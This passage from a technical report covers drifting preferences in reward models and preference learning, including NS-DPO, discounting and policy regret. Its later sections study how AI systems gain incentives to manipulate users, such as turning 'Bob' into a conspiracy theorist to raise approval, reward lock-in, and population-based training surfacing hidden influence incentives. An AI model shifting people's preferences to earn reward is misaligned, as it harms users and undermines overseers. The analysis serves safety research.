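If both conditions hold in every round, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves the rate. Outside this class, they construct cases with no significant shifts in which every algorithm can suffer a regret of at least T/8. In one case, A always beats C, while A against B and B against C are almost ties. In each round, a coin toss decides whether to reverse all these preferences. B is always a safe choice because it never loses by more than a tiny margin. But every comparison looks like a fair coin toss to the learner, so, as with the reward models that differed only on length, it can't tell from the data whether A, B or C is the safe one.

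Bradley–Terry preferences meet both conditions. The first holds because the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and a larger gap always gives a larger margin. The second holds because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. If A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C, the two smaller margins are 0.23 each and A's margin over C is 0.38, which lies between 0.23 and their sum, 0.46. Both conditions still hold if the rewards change in every round.

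Kleine Buening and Saha state that every model meets both conditions if the choice probability rises symmetrically with the reward gap. This is slightly too broad, because the counterexample above also fits that description. Its rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and its choice probability stays near 0.5 for a gap of 1 but jumps to 1 for a gap of 2, which the logistic curve does not do.

In the running example, with ten options and five stretches, the rates give these figures for 10,000 comparisons:

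| Method | Rate | Figure | Must the developer know S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta, tuned to S | √(SKT) | 707 | Yes |
| Saha and Gupta, untuned | S√(KT) | 1,581 | No |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | K√(ST) | 2,236 | No |
| Suk and Agarwal | √(LKT) | At most 707 | No |

All four figures are below 5,000, the largest possible regret, but they leave out constants and logarithms. The proven bounds for the last two methods include an extra factor of (ln T)³, which is about 780 here, so they guarantee nothing over 10,000 comparisons. The rates are a better guide to how the difficulty grows with the number of options and changes than to the size of the regret.

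Pooling users can also leave no Condorcet winner to track, because the group's choices can form a cycle even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, as the mixed predictions of three reward models did earlier. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, track the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of beating an option picked at random. A Borda winner always exists, and their algorithm can follow significant changes in it without knowing how many there will be. Its regret grows as L^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where L now counts the stretches between those changes. They prove that this is the best possible rate for the Borda winner, but it grows faster with T than the √T rates for the Condorcet winner. Pooling therefore supplies comparisons faster but can force the developer to use a target that takes more comparisons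 to follow.

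## Discounting old data and retraining as alternatives

The algorithms described so far switch between existing predictors. A developer can instead keep a single reward model and refit it so that recent comparisons count for more. This requires no pool of candidates and lets the model learn preferences that nobody foresaw, but the model has to relearn anything it forgets.

### Schedules, windows and discounts

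The simplest policy is to retrain every few months on everything collected so far. New comparisons enter the training data, but old ones can outnumber them for a long time. If data arrives at a steady rate and preferences change after two years, only a ninth of the comparisons reflect the new preferences three months later.

A sliding window trains on the latest W time steps and drops the rest. Discounting keeps everything but multiplies each comparison's loss by γ, a number slightly below 1, for each time step of its age. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.95 the whole history weighs as much as 20 fresh time steps, which is the method's memory. At that γ, a comparison loses half its weight every 13.5 steps. A time step may be a day, a week or a batch, so the same γ can mean a memory of 20 comparisons or 20,000.

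A window of 39 steps averages out noise as well as a discount factor of 0.95 does. After an abrupt change in preferences, new comparisons make up half the total weight in about 14 steps with the discount and 20 with the window. But after 39 steps the window contains no outdated comparisons, while the discounted fit still gives them 14% of the weight.

Updating continuously with a constant step size has a similar effect. If an estimate moves a fixed fraction μ of the way towards each new observation, each update multiplies the weight of every earlier observation by 1 − μ. The correspondence is only approximate for neural networks trained by gradient descent.

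### How NS-DPO works

The best-developed version for language models is non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, first posted in 2024. It starts from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which rewards depend on the time t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The developer wants the reward function for the current time, T. Fitting a separate function to every time step would leave too little data for each, so NS-DPO fits one function to all the comparisons and discounts the older ones:

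loss = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) × ln σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ))

Comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1, and as γ approaches 1, the loss becomes that of ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). The discount scales each comparison's gradient without changing its direction. As in DPO, the reward of a response is τ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and under a reference model, plus a term that cancels in each comparison because it is the same for every response to the prompt.

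The theory covers models whose scores are linear in d features. It limits the total distance that the best parameters θ can move, called the drift budget:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

The movement can come all at once or gradually. Son and colleagues set γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), which corresponds to a memory of √(dT/B) steps. The memory therefore lengthens with the number of features, d, and shortens with the total drift, B. In their synthetic experiment, eight parameters move a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, so the formula gives a memory of 16 steps, or a γ of 0.94.

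With n comparisons, the trained model's expected reward then falls short of the best possible by order d × √B × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. Standard methods that assume fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with drift, compared with four times without it.

Even the slower rate assumes that the drift budget B stays fixed as data accumulate. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to the number of time steps, and the bound stops shrinking. Data from long ago can't reduce uncertainty about what people want now. The developer also has to know B in advance, which is at least as hard as knowing the switching rate in fixed share.

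### The Llama-2 experiments

Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three datasets with simulated drift over 100 time steps. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs that the model's implied rewards ranked correctly under the latest preferences.

The first dataset used survey answers on global issues. Preferences matched those of the United States for the first 33 steps, then shifted gradually over the next 33 to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO, with γ at 0.95, scored above 60%, while methods that ignored time scored about 55%. Adding the date to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend hardly helped.

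In the second, the labels came from one reward model until step 51, 66 or 81 and from another afterwards. The third switched or slid from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety. In the tests with a sudden switch, NS-DPO's lead reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and most labels changed. In the gradual version, it led by more than 10 points. The weights explain why the date of the switch matters:

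| Switch at step | Comparisons with new labels | Their share of the weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

After a switch at step 81, four out of five comparisons are outdated, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old preference. Discounting the older comparisons gives the new ones most of the weight.

NS-DPO, which discounts old data, matched ordinary DPO on data without drift, and also when no more than 70% of the labels changed. In the synthetic experiment, any discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.97 kept accuracy above 80%. A sliding window was more sensitive to its setting. It did best at 33 steps, about the length of the final period of stable preferences, and longer windows did worse.

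These results are good evidence that discounting works when drift is large and the discount roughly suits it, but weaker evidence about real use. For the third dataset, the formula for γ included the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The researchers constructed all the drift, and no one judged the trained models' answers. The model, Llama-2, also dates from 2023.

### Tests with real ratings

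*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) used real ratings but still had to simulate the change in preferences. The researchers took 5,011 cases from the PRISM dataset in which a person had rated four responses to the same prompt. A small network chose one response for the user and received only that response's rating, which makes this a bandit problem. After initial training, the researchers reversed all of some users' ratings, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite.

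They argue that windows and discounts forget too much. Someone who comes to prefer detailed answers to concise ones still wants them to be accurate. Their method, PEARL, keeps track of how certain the network is about each direction in its feature space. When a prediction is unusually wrong for a user, PEARL restores uncertainty only in the direction of that error, so the network explores there again. With half of the users reversed, the average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

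| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.541 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Bandit with the best sliding window tried | 0.560 |
| Regular retraining, no exploration | 0.601 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best response every time | 0.875 |

A discounted bandit scored about 6 points below PEARL with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and about 2.5 points below with 0.999. When three quarters of the users reversed their preferences, the frozen model scored 0.480, worse than random choice at 0.537. When no users reversed their preferences, PEARL and regular retraining performed about equally well.

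The largest single gain, 6 points, came from retraining at all. That retraining used only the latest 2,000 observations, so it was also a kind of sliding window, and discarding all older data can't be the whole reason the window bandit did badly. The test is also weaker evidence about selective forgetting than the argument for PEARL suggests, because each affected user's ratings reversed completely. A better test would use people who changed their minds about length but not accuracy.

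*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined how 1,554 sustained interests changed in a million records of what people engaged with online. In 77% of cases the user kept returning to the same category, in 13% the interest faded, and 1% were brief spikes. Discounting handles the first two patterns well, because repeated signals renew the weight of a recurring interest while a fading one loses weight, but a short memory would overreact to the spikes. However, engagement is only a rough guide to which answer someone would prefer.

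Discounting treats age as a sign of change. This is reasonable for a steady stream of comparisons on the same question, but much less so for preferences that people rarely mention. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated conversations spread over six months, brings back preferences that a user hasn't mentioned for more than 30 days. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, a statement from 30 days ago has only 21% of its original weight, although the user may still mean it.

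Preference models can also go out of date without the experimenter causing it, as they usually did for the least stable participants in *Moral Change or Noise?*, the kidney-allocation study. This supports retraining but doesn't establish which discount a developer should use. In a related field, *ParetoBandit* (2026) uses discounting to choose between language models whose providers update them without notice, but the drift there is in the language models rather than in people's preferences.

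### Updating continuously

How large should a constant step be? Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses an algorithm that estimates a reward function by watching another learner try to maximise it. The reward function jumps between several versions at random, at a rate η that the algorithm doesn't know. The result depends on how the step size μ compares with η:

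- If μ is much larger than η, the algorithm has time to settle before the next jump, as though the reward were fixed.
- If the two are similar, the reward keeps jumping while the algorithm is still catching up.
- If μ is much smaller than η, the algorithm learns an average of all the versions, weighted by how much time the reward spends in each.

In the running example, preferences change about every 2,000 comparisons. By analogy, a learner with a step size of 0.01 would converge between changes, while one with a step size of 0.0005 would always lag behind. With a step size of 0.00001, the learner would barely respond to each change. Over a much longer stream, it would learn a blend of the preferences that may match nobody's, like the pooled fit that gave concise and detailed answers equal reward. The analysis covers only the limit of very small steps and doesn't estimate how long it takes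 to detect a change. It also assumes that the jumps don't depend on what the observed learner does.

A larger step also means faster forgetting. Zhang (2025), in *ARF-RLHF*, trains a small scoring model on users' follow-up messages instead of comparisons. A fixed sentiment model first estimates from each message how satisfied the user was, with an accuracy of 70–76%, and the scoring model learns to predict that estimate. To limit forgetting, some of the training steps replay older data:

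| Training | Accuracy on recent data | Accuracy on older, general data |
|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 53.5% | 73.8% |
| Updating without replay | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| Updating with half replay | 56.4% | 70.9% |

Replay preserved most of the old ability but lost more than half of the gain on recent data. It can also preserve outdated scores, so Zhang's system rescores stored examples as the scoring model changes. In a test that introduced a new kind of preference every 500 steps and later reversed the earliest ones, the score for the first reversed preference fell by 9.4% with rescoring, as it should have, and rose by 7.8% without it. The rescoring formula gives the old score more weight the more the old and new scores disagree, which protects against noise but must slow the response to a complete reversal. Zhang used language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and didn't test the system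 with real users.

Continuous updating can also fail when nobody's preferences are changing. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models do 30 tasks a day for simulated users and train every night on the attempts a judge accepted. Each night's training replayed the 150 most recent examples. The 127 runs lasted up to a year.

In a simulated shop, models that learned only from attempts that had actually succeeded improved from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week. Only one of these models ran for a year, and it finished at 61. Models that judged their own work after hearing the user's reaction peaked at about 52, fell back to their starting score after two weeks, and finished the year at 5.

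A separate model that read users' reactions did better only if it distinguished approval from politeness. One version accepted messages such as warm thanks for trying as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version kept four of five runs at 53–60 points for two weeks. By day 60, those four had fallen to 9–22 points, although at most a tenth of their lessons came from failed attempts. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but the runs had only about two lessons a day. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't check whether the task was done, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures.

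The first night gives the clearest evidence that training on a failed attempt does lasting damage, because every run starts at about the same level. Of 20 shop runs that learned from users' reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 points or below. Collapsed models there stopped buying anything, so they produced no more successes to learn from. A pool of frozen reward models is safer in this respect, because a misleading comparison only shifts some weight to the wrong expert, and later comparisons shift it back.

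### Choosing between discounting and switching

| | Discounting or a window | Switching between frozen experts |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drift | New data reach half the weight after about 0.7 memories, or half a window | Fast if the pool has the right expert |
| Gradual drift | Follows smoothly, but late | Follows in steps as fine as the pool |
| Recurring drift | Relearns the preference each time | Brings back the old expert |
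| A new kind of preference | Learns it from enough data | Fails |
| Computation | A training run for every update | One pass of every expert per comparison |
| Forgetting | Permanent unless old data or models are kept | None in the experts |

Suppose that, in the running example, the share of people choosing the concise answer switches abruptly between 80% and 20% four times in 10,000 comparisons, and the developer tracks it with a discounted average updated after every comparison. With a memory of M comparisons, noise adds about 1/(4M) nats of loss per comparison, and each switch adds about 0.39 × M nats while the average catches up. The total extra loss is lowest, at about 126 nats, when the memory is about 40 comparisons. Fixed share loses at most 46 nats more than the best sequence of experts, provided that the pool includes experts for both preferences.

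Discounting does worse relative to fixed share as the model gains parameters. With ten parameters instead of one, the noise is about ten times as large, the best memory length rises to about 126 comparisons, and the extra loss rises to about 400 nats. Fixed share avoids most of this loss because its experts were trained beforehand. If none of them fits the new preference, though, its guarantee is useless, and even a slow discounted fit will eventually do better.

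When preferences drift gradually, a discounted average lags by about as many comparisons as its memory holds. If the share of comparisons favoring brevity falls steadily from 80% to 20% over 1,000 comparisons, an average with a memory of 100 is about 6 percentage points behind. A pool of experts would need finely spaced blends to track the drift as closely, which is easy for one quality such as brevity but not for dozens at once.

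So the choice depends mainly on whether the pool already contains the new preference, which the developer can test by comparing a newly trained head with the pool, as suggested earlier. If the new head performs no better, the developer should keep switching, which uses fewer resources and retains old preferences. If it performs better, the developer should retrain with a discount, using a memory much shorter than the usual time between changes but long enough to supply the data the model needs. Before retraining on data that the system may have influenced, the developer should also check that this won't lock in people's preferences.

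The two methods can be combined. A model trained with NS-DPO implies a probability for every comparison, so it can join the pool as an expert, as can reward models trained with different discounts. Adding three such models to the ten in the running example raises the tracking bound by only about 1.4 nats. After an abrupt change, fixed share can then shift weight to a model that discounts old data quickly. It can shift weight to one that discounts more slowly when preferences are stable, and to a frozen snapshot when an old preference returns.

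## Why regret guarantees do not cover drift the system causes

In most of the examples so far, people's preferences changed for reasons outside the system. But an AI system trained on a reward model talks to the same people whose choices train the next reward model, and it can change what they want. The regret bounds become much less informative when this happens, although they still hold because their proofs let an opponent choose each outcome after watching the learner.

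### Regret on choices people would not have made

Suppose a system gives long answers for a year and its users come to like them. Regret compares the learner with each expert on the choices these users made. It doesn't account for the choices they would have made after a year of short answers.

Arora and colleagues call the standard comparison peculiar because it evaluates alternative actions using people's reactions to what the learner actually did. It also lets a learner achieve low regret either by performing well or by making every alternative look just as bad. In their example, a learner finds an action that makes people dislike whatever comes next and repeats it forever. Its losses are as large as possible, but so are those of every alternative, so its regret stops growing.

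Policy regret removes this loophole by letting the history change too:

policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Here fₜ gives the loss in round t as a function of all the learner's actions so far. The x's are the actions it actually took, and y is one action repeated from the start. If the learner chooses at random, the first sum is an average over its choices. Standard regret instead uses fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) in the second sum, so it changes only the latest action. If people don't react to the system's past behaviour, the two definitions agree.

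### People who never forget

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against everyone. Arora and colleagues' proof needs only the first round:

1. Take any learner, and pick an option y that it chooses first with some probability p above zero. With ten options, at least one has a probability of 10% or more.
2. Imagine a person who is content with everything, at a loss of 0, unless y came first. In that case they dislike everything from then on, at a loss of 1 per round.
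3. The learner's expected loss is about p × T over T rounds, which is at least 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. Repeating any other option from the start would have lost nothing.

Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the learner does later, because the damage occurs before the learner has any evidence. But standard regret is zero, because all the options do equally well after the first round.

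The picture improves if people react only to the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm and make it hold each choice for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The algorithm then receives the block's average loss as though it were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the previous choice, and the rest show how people respond once they have settled. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

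τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks leave less of the data contaminated but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With the best block length τ, policy regret for a choice among a fixed set of options grows as T^(2/3) instead of the usual √T. Dekel and others later proved that no bandit algorithm can improve on that rate in general.

In practice, a useful guarantee takes a lot of data. Suppose there are ten options and people remember ten rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the policy regret bound that Arora and colleagues quote for EXP3, a bandit version of exponential weights, exceeds 10,000, so it guarantees nothing. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 222,000, or 0.22 per round.

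### Can a learner have low regret of both kinds?

Policy regret can conflict with standard regret, so it is not just a stricter version of the same measure. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where low regret of one kind guarantees high regret of the other. The learner earns nothing if its last two actions differed. If they were the same, it earns half a point for repeating that action and a full point for switching. Users might respond similarly, enjoying a surprise from a consistent assistant but losing patience with an erratic one.

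Repeating one action forever earns half a point per round, which is the best the learner can do in the long run. Measured by standard regret, though, it always looks half a point worse than switching. A learner can keep standard regret low only by earning almost nothing, so that no alternative looks better.

The same paper proves that the conflict disappears if both sides pursue their own interests with stable learning algorithms, meaning ones whose behaviour barely depends on the last few rounds. Exponential weights is one such algorithm. This is reassuring if people adjust to an AI system as gradually, but the result covers only reactions to the last m rounds, where m must grow more slowly than √T. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so the result gives little assurance about a change of outlook that builds up over thousands of interactions.

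*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies Markov games, in which both sides' actions also change a shared state. It finds that policy regret can again grow in proportion to T when the other side has unlimited memory. Even when the other side's memory is limited, learning may take exponentially many rounds if its way of reacting can change over time. If that way of reacting stays fixed, regret can still grow with the number of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. Regret falls to order √T only if the other side also responds similarly to similar policies.

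Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same √T rate when the learner sees only part of the state, and proves that no algorithm has a better one. This is closer to an AI system's position, since it can't observe a user's opinions directly. The algorithm considers models of the environment and the other side's responses, picks the most favourable one that is consistent with the data, and uses the policy that looks best under it. After each change of policy, it discards the first m − 1 episodes while the other side adjusts. It keeps the policy for at most 2 further episodes the first time, then 4, then 8 and so on, but drops it early if the data contradict the model used to choose it. Without this early stop, one bad choice could last for a fixed fraction of the run.

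Applied to people, the method could learn how they respond to manipulation by trying it on them, because it favours policies whose effects are still uncertain. Its guarantee also holds only if the true pattern of responses is among the candidate models. That pattern must be smooth and must not change over time, and people must respond only to the last m policies, although Arora extends the theory to memories that fade geometrically. Someone who changes their outlook after one conversation and never changes back fits neither assumption about memory. The positive results therefore exclude lasting influence, which is the kind that matters most.

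### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Policy regret accounts for how people would have reacted, but it still needs a loss function, and people may judge the same event differently after the system has changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) to model this explicitly. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of possible cognitive states for the person, each with its own reward function. The AI's actions can affect both the outside world and the person's cognitive state.

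In their main example, a system can leave a user called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Leaving him alone returns him to his original views. These are his rewards, taken from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical:

| Bob's current state | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
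|---|---|---|
| Original views | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises current approval, the sum of each step's reward as Bob judges it at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and argue that recommender systems trained on clicks maximise roughly the same thing. Over H steps, leaving Bob alone yields 10H. Influencing him at every step yields −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200.

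| Horizon in steps | Always leave him alone | Always influence him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the best policy always influences Bob. But Bob's original self would want the system never to influence him, even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Low policy regret doesn't protect Bob either. His state depends only on the system's last action, so he meets the short-memory condition that the positive results require. But if success is measured by current approval, the best fixed action is to influence him at every step. Over 10,000 steps, a system that left him alone would have a policy regret of 899,800. To keep policy regret low, a learner would have to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

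Even if the numbers are right, concluding that influencing Bob is best because he ends up much more satisfied assumes, as Carroll and colleagues point out, that one can add up rewards over time and compare them between different versions of a person. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting Bob's original self raise his objection in proportion to the horizon doesn't help, because his later self could raise his approval in response, and each would keep raising his number to exceed the other's.

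Reward models trained on comparisons have a more basic problem, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward within one state of mind. If we subtract 150 from both of the conspiracy theorist's rewards, they become −250 for being left alone and −50 for conspiracy theories. His choices would be the same, but the system would never gain reward by influencing Bob. Whether the system has a reason to change Bob therefore depends on a constant that can't be inferred from his comparisons. In practice, that constant would depend on how the developer normalises scores. Clicks do fix the constant, because a click counts as one whoever makes it, but that is a decision about what to count, and it doesn't show that the two Bobs are equally well off.

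The rewards and transitions also don't determine which influence is acceptable. They are the same in Bob's example as in one where an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of such nudges once she has energy. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, yet any rule based only on rewards and transitions must treat the two cases the same way.

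### An excellent tracker of a changed person

Fixed share can track Bob's comparisons with two experts. One gives him a 0.2 probability of choosing conspiracy content, which matches his original choices, and the other gives 0.8, which matches his choices as a conspiracy theorist. Bob changes once over 10,000 comparisons. With the best switching rate, fixed share has a tracking regret of at most 10.9 nats, and by the lag formula it switches experts about 11 comparisons after he changes.

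The tracker would do equally well if Bob had changed his mind after careful reading, or if the system had never changed him, because all three versions of Bob are equally predictable, at 0.50 nats per comparison. Measuring policy regret by log loss wouldn't reveal a problem, since leaving Bob alone would not have improved the predictions.

It might even have made them worse. If Bob chose conspiracy content 95% of the time after becoming a conspiracy theorist, the correct expert's loss would fall to 0.20 nats per comparison. Over 10,000 comparisons, converting him at the start would reduce the total loss by about 3,000 nats, far more than any of the reductions from tuning the switching rate. A system that could influence people and was designed to minimize prediction loss would have an incentive to make them more predictable.

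How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the tracker. If it only predicts, and nobody acts on its predictions, they don't affect Bob's choices. Policy regret then equals standard regret, so the tracking bound applies to both. Some other system may still be changing Bob's preferences, and the tracker will follow those changes without identifying their cause.

### Training a policy on the tracked reward

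The risk grows when the developer trains a policy to maximise the tracked reward. The tracker still updates its weights only to reflect Bob's latest choice, which creates no incentive to change him. But the policy may earn much more reward by changing Bob's preferences, if its training runs long enough for the tracker to detect the new preferences and reward the policy for satisfying them.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this incentive is common over long horizons. Their theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions, in a setting with finitely many states and no randomness. The system can move the person from the first reward function to the second by taking a particular action in a reachable state, and the change can't be undone. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise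 current approval make the change.

The proof compares a fixed loss with a gain that grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds it. The loss is fixed because reaching the right state and influencing the person takes a fixed number of steps. With Bob's numbers, the first step loses 110 compared with leaving him alone, and each later step gains 90. If each later step gained only 1, the total gain would exceed the loss after 111 steps, and if it gained 0.1, after 1,101. Bob's case isn't strictly an instance of the theorem, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is the same.

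The theorem describes the best policies, which training may not find, and it assumes that nobody can reverse the change. It also does not imply that short horizons are safe. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement immediately but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. The researchers note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But longer horizons also make slower kinds of influence possible.

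### Why retraining may lock the change in

Developers could train the policy on a fixed reward model, so that the policy can't get more reward by changing what people approve of. Carroll and colleagues show that this can fail in a different way, which they call reward lock-in. If the developer fits the reward model while Bob is a conspiracy theorist, the best policy always shows him conspiracy theories. If he later returns to his original views by chance, the policy converts him again, even though he now objects.

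Retraining from time to time doesn't necessarily break the cycle. When the developer next asks Bob what he wants, he is probably a conspiracy theorist again, and his answers reflect that. Discounting old data strengthens the effect. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, comparisons from before Bob's conversion carry only about 1% of the weight after 90 days. In fixed share, a frozen expert for his original views stays in the pool, but it has little weight and none of his new choices support it.

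A fixed reward can also drive people away from the preferences it represents. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that maximises his original reward encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, which gives him a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

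Retraining can settle in the wrong place even when the influence is mild. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. They distinguish two kinds of model:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
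- A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. To apply it to preferences, suppose that people choose the concise answer 60% of the time when the model makes no distinction between the answers, and that favouring concise answers makes people like them more. If the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ, the true probability becomes 0.5 + μ + εθ. With μ at 0.1 and ε at 0.3, retraining goes like this:

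| Model | Predicted choice of concise | Actual choice of concise |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 60% |
| After one retraining | 60% | 63% |
| After two | 63% | 63.9% |
| Stable model | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Optimal model | 75% | 67.5% |

The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε). Once the model reaches it, its predictions are exactly right and retraining changes nothing. A developer who monitors accuracy would correctly conclude that the drift has stopped, but it has stopped at 64.3% rather than the 60% people would have chosen without the system's influence.

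The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is even further from the original preference. This model overstates people's liking for concise answers by 7.5 percentage points, but doing so makes people more consistent, which lowers the average squared error from 0.2296 to 0.2250. The value is optimal only in the sense that it makes people easiest to predict, and the model achieves this by influencing them more.

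Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and people's responses aren't too sensitive to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under related conditions, all the stable and optimal models lie close together. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise treats the stable model as a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that the two can be far apart, and develop algorithms that minimise the loss directly, including the model's effect on the data. Minimising this loss makes sense for a forecaster who only wants accuracy, but for a reward model it would give the learner credit for changing people.

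The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. Like the memory assumptions in policy regret, this one leaves out people who stay changed after the model is withdrawn.

### When the experts are policies

In most of this report, experts predict people's choices. But the experts can also be policies that a developer is choosing between, as in the dueling bandits that compare versions of a language model. If an expert's weight depends on how people respond to its behaviour, it can gain weight by changing what they prefer. This can happen even if no expert was trained to look ahead, because the algorithm can favour experts that happen to have this effect.

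Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a learner could do better by changing its future data but doesn't learn to. They asked whether adding a second level of learning would lead systems to respond to such incentives when they otherwise didn't.

One of their tests resembles Bob's situation. In each round, a learner can defect or cooperate. Cooperating lowers that round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Their other test was a prediction task in which a deliberately bad prediction made later targets easier to predict.

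Ordinary learners almost never exploited the future benefit. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often cooperated or made the bad predictions, although the reward and loss functions were the same. Replacing learners more often also increased this behaviour.

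The effect appeared even when replacement depended on performance in a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is already receiving the benefit when learners are compared. A separate experiment with no population supports this explanation. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it put no weight on future rewards. Giving a learner a short horizon therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

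They also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing people a topic always increased their interest in it, and users stayed or left according to how much they liked what they saw. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. At the same accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more change than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

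As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed what they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the next learner there benefits from its actions. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The exception was small populations with very frequent replacement, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

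These are toy environments, and the researchers built the influence on users into the simulation. The experiments are good evidence that selection can expose an incentive that individual learners ignore, but they don't show how often this happens with real users.

Like population-based training, fixed share over policies shifts influence towards whichever policies have recently done well. The risk probably depends on how the developer assigns users. If each version of a language model keeps its own group of users for three months, a version that makes its users easier to please receives all the credit for doing so. If users instead switch between versions at random, as in context swapping, the other versions share that credit. A developer who tests several versions and keeps the one with the highest approval is also selecting between policies, even without a weighting algorithm.

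### Does faster tracking encourage manipulation?

A shorter detection lag could make manipulation rewarding sooner, or it could limit the harm. The argument below is based on the examples above, not on experiments.

Fast tracking can strengthen a policy's incentive to change Bob's preferences, because the policy gains nothing from changing them until the reward model reflects the change. Suppose Bob supplies one comparison per step and the reward model keeps using his original rewards for L steps after the step that changes him. Influencing him then earns −100 per step for L + 1 steps and 100 per step for the rest, so it yields more total reward than not influencing him only when the horizon exceeds about 2.2 × (L + 1) steps.

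| Detection lag | Shortest horizon at which influence pays |
|---|---|
| 0 comparisons | 3 steps |
| 12 | 29 |
| 15 | 36 |
| 500 | 1,114 |

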